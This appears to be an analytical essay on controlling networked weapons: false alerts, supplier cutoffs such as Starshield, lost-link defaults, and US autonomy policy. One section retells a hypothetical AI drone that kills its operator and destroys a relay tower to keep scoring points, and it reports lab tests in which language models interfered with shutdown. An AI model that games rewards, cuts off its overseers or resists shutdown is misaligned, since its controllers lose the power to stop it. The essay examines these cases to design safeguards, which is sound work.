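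The list had a different word, "impish", for ending an alert. Staff at the centre could not find it, and their six attempts to cancel the alert failed. The correct cancellation went out more than 40 minutes after the alert. The rule that would stop an enemy from cancelling a real warning delayed the centre in cancelling this false one. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cover 67 km in 40 minutes.

Human hesitation and inattention limited the damage. Some stations went off the air but did not dare to broadcast the warning, and others did not notice it until after the cancellation. Drones that received a properly authenticated order would have obeyed it at once.

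Hoffbeck (2020) describes a simple remedy for sending a real warning by mistake during a test. Investigators had the warning centre move the real tape from beside the test tape to a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter. This added a few seconds to a real warning but made the mistake much harder to repeat. Control software should keep live orders just as separate from exercise orders.

Much of the same failure occurred in Hawaii in January 2018. During a drill, an employee of the state's emergency agency sent phones across the islands a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The correction took 38 minutes, partly because the agency had no message ready for withdrawing an alert. The agency later required two people to send an alert and prepared a cancellation message in advance. An armed force could likewise write and test the recall before anyone sends the attack order, and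 measure how long the last weapon takes to acknowledge it.

### When the supplier gives the order

A supplier may also have the power to command or disable a customer's weapons. The company that makes a drone's software usually holds the signing key, and a satellite operator decides which terminals may connect. Security systems built to keep out intruders will accept these companies' commands because the companies are authorized to send them.

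Reuters (2025) reports that Elon Musk used such a power during a Ukrainian offensive in late September 2022. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, in southern Ukraine, and that staff disabled at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units that relied on Starlink struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said the outage made an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav fail, though Ukraine later retook the town. The three people believed Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation.

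A SpaceX spokesperson called the report "inaccurate" without naming an error. Musk had written a few months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence for the order comes from anonymous sources, but it is fairly strong because people at the front separately described losing service at about that time. One of them said the connection failed as troops advanced, which could also happen if they had moved past the edge of the coverage. But the three sources said coverage had previously reached Ukraine's pre-war border with Russia.

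The Kherson report is separate from a better-known story about Crimea, where Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had switched off coverage to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it, and Isaacson conceded that the account was flawed. An army can plan around a service it has never had, but it may find out that it has lost an existing one only in the middle of an attack. In 2022 Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon in a panic and learned little about the cause. To soldiers at the front, a deliberate cut looks the same as the software failure that took down Starlink in July 2025.

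Ukraine lost service again in October 2026, when a speed limit took effect on Starshield, SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments and armed forces. From 13 October, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began to lose their connection when they moved faster than about 160 km/h, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). Sources in Ukraine's defence ministry told Interfax-Ukraine that the cut-off varied between about 72 and 161 km/h depending on the equipment (*Комітет Сенату США вимагає зберегти для розслідувань документи щодо уповільнення Starshield*). A propeller-driven Shahed attack drone cruises at roughly 180 km/h, so an interceptor drone that stayed below the limit could not catch one, and a faster interceptor could lose its connection to its operator. The presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said Ukrainian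 forces had no warning, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones*. Ukraine's defence ministry reported on 24 October that service had returned at speeds above 400 km/h.

It is still unclear who ordered the limit. Banco and Slattery's *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) and Militarnyi report that the order came from the White House, while CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes it to Musk. Musk says that the US government controls Starshield, but President Trump and Secretary of State Marco Rubio deny any role. Two senators told SpaceX to preserve its records and answer their questions by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026). President Zelenskyy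 reported that the limit came back on 12 November, but according to Deschide.md's *WSJ*, SpaceX told Axios that nothing had changed.

In this case the network probably worked as its controllers intended, so Ukraine had no flaw to fix, as it would have had after a false order from an enemy. Ukraine could not revoke the controllers' authority. It could only look for backup links, as its defence ministry did, or persuade whoever controlled the setting to change it.

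### Can the United States switch off an ally's F-35?

In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The American office that runs the programme answered, "There is no kill switch", according to Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025). Lockheed Martin's *About the F-35* calls the idea a "false narrative". Switzerland said that nobody could block its jets from outside, and Belgium's defence chief saw no indication that this was possible.

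These denials are not neutral evidence, because they come from a manufacturer that wants to sell more jets and from governments that had already chosen the F-35. They are still believable. If the function existed, an enemy who learned how to trigger it might disable American jets too, an objection Thomas Power once raised to a destruct signal. Using it even once would also frighten off other buyers.

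The United States hardly needs a kill switch for exported F-35s, because it can weaken them by withholding updates and spare parts. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains that before each mission, crews load files that describe enemy air defences and help plan a route around them. Eleven customer countries pay for an American unit to program and test these files, and US policy bars those countries from running independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and received a final refusal in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that without updates, the jets could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down. A shortage of spare parts would then ground them.

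Israel is the only F-35 customer that has negotiated the right to install its own software and operate outside the shared logistics network. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system and blocked delivery of jets that Turkey had already paid for. But it has not cut off any customer's fleet already in service.

In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that a customer could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. The Aviationist's *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (2026) replies that cryptography and the need for maintenance severely limit what a customer could do. TWZ doubts that a customer that got past the software's protections could recreate the mission planning data by itself. Justin Bronk of RUSI argues that a country that also relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications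 and munitions has bigger problems than the F-35's files.

A force that uses cheap attack drones depends on its supplier for new drones at least as much as for updates. If it flew 1,000 drones a day, it would use up a stock of 50,000 in 50 days. Excalibur shells lost most of their accuracy to Russian jamming in six weeks, so the drones' software might become obsolete at about the time the stock ran out.

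A customer can protect itself from unwanted updates by requiring two signatures on each release, the maker's and its own. The drones would then refuse any release that the customer had not approved, but each update would have to wait while the customer tested it. Two signatures do not help if the maker withholds updates. To update the drones without the maker, the customer needs the source code, the tools to build it, the power to replace the maker's key, and engineers who have practised doing so.

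### A controller that works around its operator

A genuine and correct stop order can also fail because the software it is meant to stop acts to avoid it. The best-known illustration is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told at a London conference in 2023. In the story, an AI drone earned points for destroying air defence sites, but its human operator sometimes refused permission to strike. The drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. After its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send the refusals.

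No such test took place. According to *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023), an Air Force spokesperson called the scenario "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton said he had misspoken when he presented it as a simulation. The story is therefore no evidence of how often such behaviour happens, but it does illustrate a real design error, which a small calculation makes clear.

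Suppose the operator would refuse strikes on three of ten sites. Under the first scoring rule, the drone strikes unless it receives a refusal. Under the second, it scores only for strikes that the operator has approved.

| What the drone does | 10 points for every site destroyed | 10 points for every approved strike |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the link open | 70 | 70 |
| Destroys the tower first | 100 | 0 |

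If silence counts as permission, the drone gains 30 points by cutting the link. Its designers could penalize attacks on the tower, but the drone could gain the same 30 points by flying behind a hill to lose the signal. If only approved strikes count, the drone scores nothing while the link is broken, so it does best by keeping the operator in contact. It could still score 100 by getting the operator to approve all ten strikes, so it might learn to report doubtful targets with too much confidence. Operators therefore need to see the camera picture as well as the software's assessment.

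Since 2025, researchers have found in laboratory tests that some AI language models interfere with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in some cases even after being told to allow the shutdown. Other models complied, and the tests did not involve weapons. The results are still a good reason to keep the stop function out of reach of any software that plans the mission. The small separate recall program that could protect a fleet from software errors would also help, provided the planning software cannot alter it, switch it off or filter its messages. If commanders give spoken orders through a language model, they should also have a separate stop button.

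### What the safeguards cost

No single safeguard covers all of these cases. Some also slow down an attack.

| Safeguard | Drone boat, 2025 | False alert, 1971 | Starshield limit, 2026 | Delay to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | Would probably have prevented it | Would probably have prevented it | Would help only if Ukraine's approval were required | Seconds to minutes |
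| Limit on an order's reach | No help, as one boat was enough | Would have limited it to some stations | Might have limited it to some units | Minutes for a large fleet |
| Physical interlock | Would probably have prevented it | The drawer made a repeat less likely | No help | Mostly before launch |
| Protected log | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards | Could show who gave the order | Almost none |
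| Separate stop power | Could have shortened it | Existed, but staff could not find the word | No help | None |

The effectiveness of two-person approval depends on how carefully the second person checks each order. Suppose one order in 1,000 is a mistake. If the second person catches nine mistakes in ten, one order in 10,000 is a mistake that gets approved, but if that person catches only half, it is one in 2,000.

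How much the delay for a second person's approval matters depends on the target. A vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels 250 metres during a 30-second approval. If one strike order in 1,000 is mistaken, the second person catches nine in ten of those mistakes, and the delay loses 5 per cent of moving targets, approval is worthwhile only if a mistaken strike does more harm than about 56 successful strikes do good (0.05 ÷ 0.0009). For a fuel depot, where the delay might lose one target in 1,000, the threshold is about one successful strike. A force can therefore justify two-person approval much more easily for fixed targets, fleet-wide orders and software releases than for a drone chasing a lorry. Near civilians or friendly troops, a mistake may do enough harm to justify approval in every case.

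A limit on how many robots one command can reach gives people time to notice an error. For example, if a commander tries to redirect 500 drones using a wrong map reference, and the mistake becomes obvious within three minutes, the limit could keep the command from reaching all of them.

- One order to all 500 sends every drone to the wrong place.
- Orders to 20 drones at a time, one minute apart, send 60 to the wrong place, but the last group gets its order after 24 minutes.
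- An order to 20, then to 60 three minutes later, then to the other 420 after another three minutes sends only 20 to the wrong place, and everybody has the order within six minutes.

The growing groups work best here, as in a staged software rollout. But if the error took ten minutes to show, all 500 would go to the wrong place, compared with 200 using the steady groups of 20. Six minutes is a long time if the target is moving, and the enemy can more easily shoot down small groups one after another.

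Each drone can enforce part of the limit by refusing attack orders addressed to more than its own group, but a careless operator or an intruder could still send the same order to 25 groups in a row. Preventing that requires a separate computer that counts orders and must countersign each one, and a failure of that computer could block an attack. The limit should not apply to recalls, which may have to reach a whole swarm at once.

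Physical interlocks slow preparation on the ground. If a technician needs two minutes to reach a boat and press its button, preparing 100 boats takes one person more than three hours, or ten people 20 minutes. At sea there is nobody to press the button, so an armed boat needs an interlock that responds to its surroundings. Artillery fuzes have long worked this way, arming only after the shock of firing and the spin of flight. A drone boat could have a sensor in its towing hook that keeps the engine off while a line is attached, but a faulty sensor would disable an otherwise working boat.

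A log should record who gave an order, under whose authority, to which weapons and when. If each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, nobody can change an old entry without changing all the later ones, and a copy held by a second organisation makes it difficult to replace the whole log. This adds almost no delay, because the system can write the entry as it sends the order. But a log identifies people only if each has a separate key. If a company and a government can both change a setting through one shared account, the log won't show which of them did it. The customer also needs access to the log. Interfax-Ukraine, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate the Starshield restrictions, so finding out who imposed them may depend on records that SpaceX keeps.

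Separating the power to stop from the power to attack does not slow an attack. An attack could require two signatures and a stop only one, with different keys, so that a scout who sees civilians can halt a strike but cannot order one. But the more people who can stop an attack, the more keys an enemy can steal. If 50 people hold stop keys and each key has a one in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a given week, the enemy has about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least one that week (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). A force can limit the damage by letting each key stop only nearby weapons, and only for ten minutes. The attack then resumes unless a senior officer confirms the stop. This works for drones that can circle while they wait. If a munition can only hit or abort, the scout's stop has to be final, so the force should give out fewer stop keys for it.

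## What should a weapon do when the link goes silent?

A stop order is useless if the weapon cannot receive it, so every networked weapon needs a lost-link behaviour. Its designers choose this behaviour long before anyone knows why the link will fail or what the commander will want at that moment. An enemy who works out what the behaviour is can trigger it by cutting the link.

### Jamming and other causes of silence

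A jammer drowns out a signal with radio noise, and it works best close to the receiver because, in open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If a drone flies straight from its operator toward an equally powerful jammer 11 km away, the operator's signal is 100 times as strong as the noise after 1 km, but the noise is 100 times as strong as the signal when the drone is 1 km from the jammer. A jammer beside a likely target can therefore cut the link on the final approach even if it leaves most of the flight undisturbed.

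The link can also fail in only one direction. The crew's receiver is much farther from the jammer than the drone is, so the video may keep arriving after the drone stops receiving orders. The crew might watch a bus pull up beside the target and have no way to call the drone off.

Silence has many other possible causes, and the weapon cannot distinguish them. The Hornet drone connects to its operator through a Starlink terminal, and its antenna sometimes loses the satellite in a steep dive, according to a Business Insider report relayed by UNIAN. The drone can therefore break its own link by attacking. A hill, a burnt-out radio, a satellite outage or a destroyed headquarters can also break the link. Or the commander may have nothing to say, but designers can rule this out by having the control station send a short signed message, often called a heartbeat, at regular intervals.

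A weapon can collect clues about why the link went silent. If its receiver measures strong noise, jamming is likely. If the channel is quiet, the sender or the radio has probably failed. If the nine other drones in its group still receive the heartbeat, the fault is probably its own, and the others may be able to relay orders to it. But an enemy who has just destroyed a headquarters may well jam the remaining weapons too, and an intruder in the control network can cut off a fleet without jamming it. Even a correct diagnosis does not settle the most important question, whether the commander still wants the attack.

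### Seven possible defaults

| Default | What an enemy gains by cutting the link | Other drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | Little protection, but nobody can call the weapon off if the enemy has put a decoy in its path | The strike goes ahead despite a ceasefire or the arrival of civilians |
| Return | The target survives, and the drone may lead the enemy to its crew | A drone that saves enough battery to fly home can reach only half as far |
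| Loiter | Time to move the target or shoot down the circling drone | The battery runs out, so the weapon needs another default afterwards |
| Idle, for boats and ground vehicles | A stationary vehicle to capture or destroy | A drifting boat endangers other vessels |
| Land | Possibly an intact weapon, with its keys and software | An armed weapon may come down among civilians |
| Disarm | The attack fails, and the enemy may recover the weapon | People in its path cannot see that it is harmless |
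| Self-destruct | Every weapon that the jamming reaches | Debris falls wherever the weapon happens to be |

If a weapon is set to do anything but continue its mission when the link goes silent, an enemy can achieve much of the effect of a false recall by jamming the link, without needing a key. Signed commands do not prevent this, because jamming leaves no message to check. Self-destruction is the worst default for a fleet under jamming. General Power worried about an enemy learning a destruct code, but with this default the enemy would only need to jam the link.

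Continuing has become common in Ukraine, where many drones have a "target lock" like the Shrike's. UNIAN also reports Ukraine's claim that some of the drones that attacked Russian air bases in June 2025 lost their signal, followed a planned route with the help of AI, and activated their warheads automatically when they detected targets. Continuing made sense there because the targets were parked military aircraft. It would be much harder to justify on a street where a lorry might be gone before the drone arrived.

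Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that an unwanted strike does as much harm as 50 successful attacks do good. If a is the chance that the commander would want to stop a weapon that has lost its link, then by a rough calculation stopping is better when 50 × a is greater than 1 − a, or when a is above about 2 per cent.

The answer also depends on how the enemy reacts. Suppose a is 3 per cent, every wanted attack succeeds unless the drone stops, and every recall works as long as the link does. The enemy jams 30 per cent of drones if jammed drones keep coming, but might jam 80 per cent if jammed drones turn back. The table gives the average gain per drone, counting one successful strike as 1.

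| Default | Enemy jams 30% in either case | Enemy jams 80% of drones that would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Stop | 0.68 | 0.19 |

If the enemy responds in this way, stopping is the better default only when a is above about 5 per cent. Designers should therefore expect more silence in battle than in tests, especially if the weapon stops whenever the link fails.

A weapon can also change its default during the flight. It might return if the link fails before the operator has marked a target, and continue if the link fails a few seconds before impact. Over a town, where the commander is more likely to want to stop the attack, it might break off in either case.

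### Bombers that turned back

American nuclear bombers followed the opposite rule from target lock. Under "positive control", first known as "Fail Safe", a crew flew to a set point and turned back unless it had received an order to proceed. A 1958 memorandum published by the Office of the Historian records that the Air Force chief of staff had already told Strategic Air Command to launch its alert bombers this way in any defence emergency.

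In tests, the order to proceed, the "go" word, had reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. If that rate had held in war, five bombers in every hundred would have gone home despite a genuine order to attack. The chief of staff hoped to get close to 100 per cent, but tests could not show how many transmitters would survive a Soviet attack. SAC accepted the loss because a mistaken attack would do far more harm. If a mistaken nuclear attack is thousands of times worse than a missed one, even a tiny chance of a mistake justifies turning back.

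The rule gave the Soviet Union a reason to attack American communications, since bombers that received no order would not reach their targets. SAC responded mainly by adding spare ways to send the order. From February 1961 it kept a command post in the air in case its headquarters was destroyed, according to Burr (2010), the editor of a National Security Archive collection of Air Force films. SAC also sent crews frequent test messages that needed no reply during a trial in late 1958 that kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock. A crew that stopped receiving them would know the link had a problem before reaching the turning point.

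Crews waited for the order and also checked that it was genuine. The National Interest's *Nuclear War*, a veteran's recollection, describes circling crews opening secret decoders to validate the codes that SAC sent from Omaha. Nothing mechanical made them turn back, though. Burr cites a former B-52 airman, Don Clawson, who wrote that the aircraft had no electronic lock to keep the crew from arming and dropping its bombs. Positive control therefore depended on trained people following a rule. A drone can follow the same rule without a crew's temptation to break it, but it will also turn back even when any human could see that the war has started.

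Waiting in the air is also dangerous. The United States ended its airborne nuclear alert after B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive debris. A loitering drone carries a far less dangerous payload, but a force that keeps hundreds of armed drones circling while they wait for permission should expect some to crash.

### Two bombs and a preset point

A falling bomb cannot go home, so its designers have to choose somewhere for it to land. On 15 December 2020 an F-16 dropped two modified Small Diameter Bombs over a test range in the first flight demonstration of Golden Horde, an American programme for weapons that cooperate in flight. Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021) describes what happened:

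1. The bombs set up a link with each other, and their sensors detected a GPS jammer.
2. Each bomb carried rules that a mission planner had loaded before the flight. Under these rules, the jammer was not the most important target.
3. Working together, the bombs identified the two targets with the highest priority.
4. The bombs had the wrong software load, so their guidance commands never reached the navigation system.
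5. Without updated target locations, both bombs hit a preset fail-safe point.

The radio link worked throughout, but communication failed inside the bombs, between the part that chose targets and the part that steered. A lost-link rule that monitored only the radio would not have detected this. The bombs still fell back on the preset point because the navigation system used it whenever it had no new target, whatever the reason. Designers of other weapons should likewise trigger the default when fresh and valid instructions are missing.

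The preset point limited the damage from the software error, but the point also had to be correct. The planner loaded it before the flight, and a different mistake in the load could have corrupted it. On a test range the point can be empty ground, but in war a field that was empty at dawn may have refugees in it by noon. A bomb that glides a long way may also need several points, because it cannot turn back to one it has already passed. An enemy who could trigger this default would save the target and waste the bomb, and one who knew the point could keep its troops away from it.

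The laboratory's principal investigator was pleased with how the bombs cooperated and said the team understood why they had missed. The fail-safe also worked in the test, though the evidence comes from only two bombs.

### More than a dozen idle boats

In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats began to reject their inputs and automatically idled. They were "dead" in the water and soon became a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprints part of the *Wall Street Journal*'s November 2025 report on the exercise.

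The boats depended on Lattice, control software made by the American defence company Anduril. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused the company of safety violations and of misguiding the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software's configuration was corrected at once. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely. Sherwood News reported that more than a dozen boats shut down.

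Anduril replied that faults ought to appear in such events. Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, summarises its argument that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions. Anduril wrote that "several" boats had to be towed because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. It also called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The reply is fair about the purpose of testing, and nobody is reported to have been hurt. But it doesn't address the sailors' complaint about how the company behaved, and a low failure rate is less reassuring when one fault stops more than a dozen boats at once.

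Idling is a sensible default for one boat. In the harbour accident a month later, the drone boat would not have capsized its towboat if it had cut its engine. But a fault shared by many boats will make them all idle at once, which is dangerous in a busy area. Tests on one boat at a time will not reveal this danger.

The Navy boats also lacked a quick way out of the default. They were rejecting inputs, so nobody could order them to start again, and people had to fetch them. In the Starlink outage that August, by contrast, boats drifted for less than an hour. When boats reject inputs, a separate restart path that bypasses the main control software would shorten the failure, but it needs its own keys to keep an enemy from restarting armed boats. Boats could also motor slowly, with their lights on, to a preset waiting area away from shipping, as long as their navigation still works.

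If a fleet idles when it loses its link, an enemy could jam the link and attack the stationary armed boats or tow them away. In wartime, a navy would have to send crews to recover the boats under fire.

### Permission that runs out

A commander can also give a weapon permission to attack for a limited time and renew it during the flight. If the renewals stop, the permission lapses and the weapon follows a default, such as returning or disarming. Positive control is similar but has only one checkpoint. Because expiring permission must be renewed repeatedly, a drone that has lost contact cannot hunt for hours on an order its commander now regrets.

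Suppose the control station sends a renewal every two minutes, ordinary interference destroys 30 per cent of them, and permission lapses after five losses in a row. The chance that any particular five renewals are all lost is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. But a two-hour flight contains 60 renewals, and a run of five losses could start at almost any of them, so the chance that permission lapses at least once during the flight is about 9 per cent.

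| Permission lapses after | Time since the last renewal | Distance flown at 100 km/h | Chance of a false lapse in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 missed renewals | 6 minutes | 10 km | 69% |
| 5 missed renewals | 10 minutes | 17 km | 9% |
| 7 missed renewals | 14 minutes | 23 km | 0.8% |
| 10 missed renewals | 20 minutes | 33 km | 0.02% |

A longer limit prevents false lapses but lets the drone fly farther on old permission. Repeating each renewal is better. If the station sends each one three times, a few seconds apart, and the losses are independent, all three copies are lost for only 2.7 per cent of renewals. Permission could then lapse after two missed renewals, or four minutes, with a false lapse on about 4 per cent of flights. Real losses are not fully independent, because a hill or a burst of interference can block several messages in a row, so the true rates would be higher.

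None of this helps against sustained jamming. If the limit is ten minutes, permission expires whenever jamming blocks every renewal for that long, so the enemy only has to jam a stretch of about 17 km before the target. A drone crossing a wide belt of jammers will lose its permission before it arrives unless the limit is longer than the crossing takes. Expiring permission suits patrols, where a drone may search for hours while the situation changes, but it works badly for an assault through heavy jamming.

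A fixed expiry time, loaded before launch, requires no messages. If a ceasefire begins at noon, the crew can set every drone's permission to end at 11:59, and no jammer can extend it or cut it short. This works only for changes that the commander can foresee, so it would not have helped in the case of the bus.

### The case for weapons with no link

Some designers draw a more radical conclusion and leave out the link altogether. Their argument runs as follows:

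1. Enemies jam links, so a weapon that depends on one will often fail.
2. Enemies can hack links, so a weapon that accepts orders may accept false ones.
3. A weapon with no link has neither problem, so full autonomy is safer.

The claim about jamming is well supported. Anduril says heavy electronic warfare early in the war in Ukraine cut many drones' hit rates to 10 to 15 per cent. Anduril's own Altius drones proved vulnerable, and Sherwood News, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that they have been pulled from the battlefield.

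Jamming is a reason to give a weapon guidance that works without a link, but not to remove the link. If a drone continues its mission by default when the link is lost, jamming makes it behave as it would with no receiver. If the jamming is weak or late, the commander can still stop it.

Armed forces also use a link that radio noise cannot disrupt. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries orders and video as light. These drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* credits Russia with developing them and describes cables miles long. The pilot can change targets or break off the attack until impact, and an enemy with only a transmitter cannot send signals to the drone.

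The cable solves the problem only for some weapons. The drone has to carry the whole cable, which takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or battery, and a drone with a range of 200 km can hardly trail a cable that far. The cable can also snag on a tree or break, so the weapon still needs a default response to silence, though jamming can be ruled out as the cause. Because each cable connects one drone to one station, cables are a poor way to control a swarm, but a thief who takes over one station does not gain the whole fleet.

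The claim about hacking is true in principle, and Pentagon testers have taken over weapon systems. Removing the receiver stops false orders, but a weapon can still be misled or corrupted in other ways, since an unlinked drone still runs software that somebody loaded before launch. The wrong software load at Golden Horde and a poisoned recognition model would both do damage without any radio, and nobody could then send a correction.

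An enemy can also mislead the drone through its sensors. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, people have begun hanging plastic sheets over gas tanks so that the cameras on Russian drones do not recognise their shape, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a Slovenian report. They are protecting themselves, but an army could use the same method to steer drones towards the wrong object.

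As a compromise between a full link and none, a weapon could carry a receiver that accepts only an order to stop. Someone who stole its key could then stop an attack but not redirect it. In the earlier invented example, with a separate code for each weapon, a recall signal was worth having if the chance of a false recall was below 40 per cent. If jamming lets only 20 per cent of recalls through instead of 80, the limit falls to 10 per cent, but a well-protected key should still keep the chance below that.

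Whether autonomy is safer depends on whose safety is at issue. A weapon with no link is safer from enemy interference, but it may be more dangerous to people near the target because nobody can correct a mistake after launch.

The best-documented case so far is an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises the *New York Times* investigation. Ukrainian officials and experts concluded that operators had sent the drone to that station and that it selected its own target on the final approach, using software that had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building next to the station and exploded there.

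The evidence for autonomy is strong but incomplete. Investigators found no antennas for remote control. Similarly, Litnarovych (2026), in *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*, reports that the adviser Serhii Beskrestnov had earlier described a Molniya attack drone with only a camera and a computer. But as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna might have followed a programmed route rather than chosen its target. The stronger evidence is an unencrypted computer module on which experts found pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

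A link might not have saved the three people. The operators had chosen a petrol station as the destination, and nothing suggests that they would have called off the attack. But without a link, they could not see the people there and change their minds, or steer round the building.

Armies have always fired shells that nobody can recall, and a defender of unlinked weapons can cite them as a precedent. The comparison works for short flights at fixed targets, but it weakens the longer a weapon flies and the more freely it chooses its target. Suppose civilians come close to a target once an hour on average, at random times. The chance that somebody arrives is under 2 per cent during a shell's one-minute flight and about 86 per cent during a drone's two-hour flight. A shell also lands at or near the point where a person aimed it, while a drone that looks for propane tanks may find one that the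 drone's owner never considered.

Some of the demand for autonomy has little to do with safety. UNIAN describes how autonomy could help Ukraine's smaller army by reducing each operator's decisions and perhaps letting one person control many drones. That is a real military advantage, but it would exist even without jamming or hacking. It also does not require drones without receivers, since one person can stop a hundred drones with a single order. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, thinks full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for armed forces.

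## What do military rules and the law of war require?

The law of war does not forbid weapons that nobody can recall. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This duty applies only to people who can stop the attack, so few lawyers object when armed forces fire shells and ballistic missiles, which cannot be recalled. A force that leaves the receiver out of a drone therefore bears less legal responsibility than one that installs a receiver and does not use it.

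The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines is stricter. It allows drifting contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, and it bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. The mine rule amounts to a lost-link rule with a time limit, but no similar treaty covers drones. The most detailed rules for drones come from individual governments.

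### Directive 3000.09

The best known of these rules is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which covers armed drones, missiles and guided munitions that can carry out part of an attack by themselves. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Shrike is semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target and the software only steers.

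Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles.

| Subject | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask an operator | How wide the area and how long the time may be |
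| Tampering | Anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that match the harm an intruder could do | Any minimum, such as signed orders |
| Lost communications | No specific rule | The choice of lost-link behaviour |
| Stopping the weapon | Clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate its functions | Whether an operator must be able to do this in flight, except for "operator-supervised" weapons |
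| Software changes | Testing of any change after the first operational tests, to confirm that critical safety features still work | How much testing is enough, which the Pentagon's test director decides |

The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. A munition like the original Harpy is hard to reconcile with that principle.

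The directive's drafters clearly considered hacking and jamming. Its glossary repeats a 2012 list of possible causes of failure that includes jamming, spoofing, coding errors and infiltration of the supply chain (Human Rights Watch, 2023). But the directive does not limit how many weapons one order, key or software release may reach, or require a staged rollout. A program office could meet every requirement in the table with 50,000 drones that share a single secret, if reviewers considered that protection appropriate.

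Before a weapon enters service, reviewers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The delay at Dhahran shows why speed matters. The directive therefore pushes makers to build a fast update channel but leaves them to decide how well to protect it.

### The lost-communications rule of 2012

The first version of the directive, from 2012, did require designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications failed or degraded, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, a jammed drone could finish its attack on a tank the operator had chosen but could not look for another target.

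That sentence is missing from the 2023 version, which *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) calls the first major update since 2012. Scharre led the group that drafted the original. Removing the sentence may make little practical difference, because a drone is no longer exempt from senior approval if its makers intend it to work autonomously in any mode. A drone that hunts for tanks when jammed therefore needs that approval. But the 2012 sentence was easier to enforce, because a tester could cut the link and watch what the drone did. The 2023 rule works only if somebody notices that a lost-link setting is an autonomous mode and sends it for review.

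### A presidential order and a missed deadline

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the 2023 version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The online journal Just Security still described the update as pending in July, and no new version seems to have become public since. The 2023 text is therefore the best guide to current policy, though the Pentagon may have already changed its practice.

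NSPM-11 requires AI systems for national security to be "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition has no time limit, so engineers would meet it if they saw that a drone had bombed the wrong building and corrected its software a week later. An updated directive could state whether correction has to be possible before impact.

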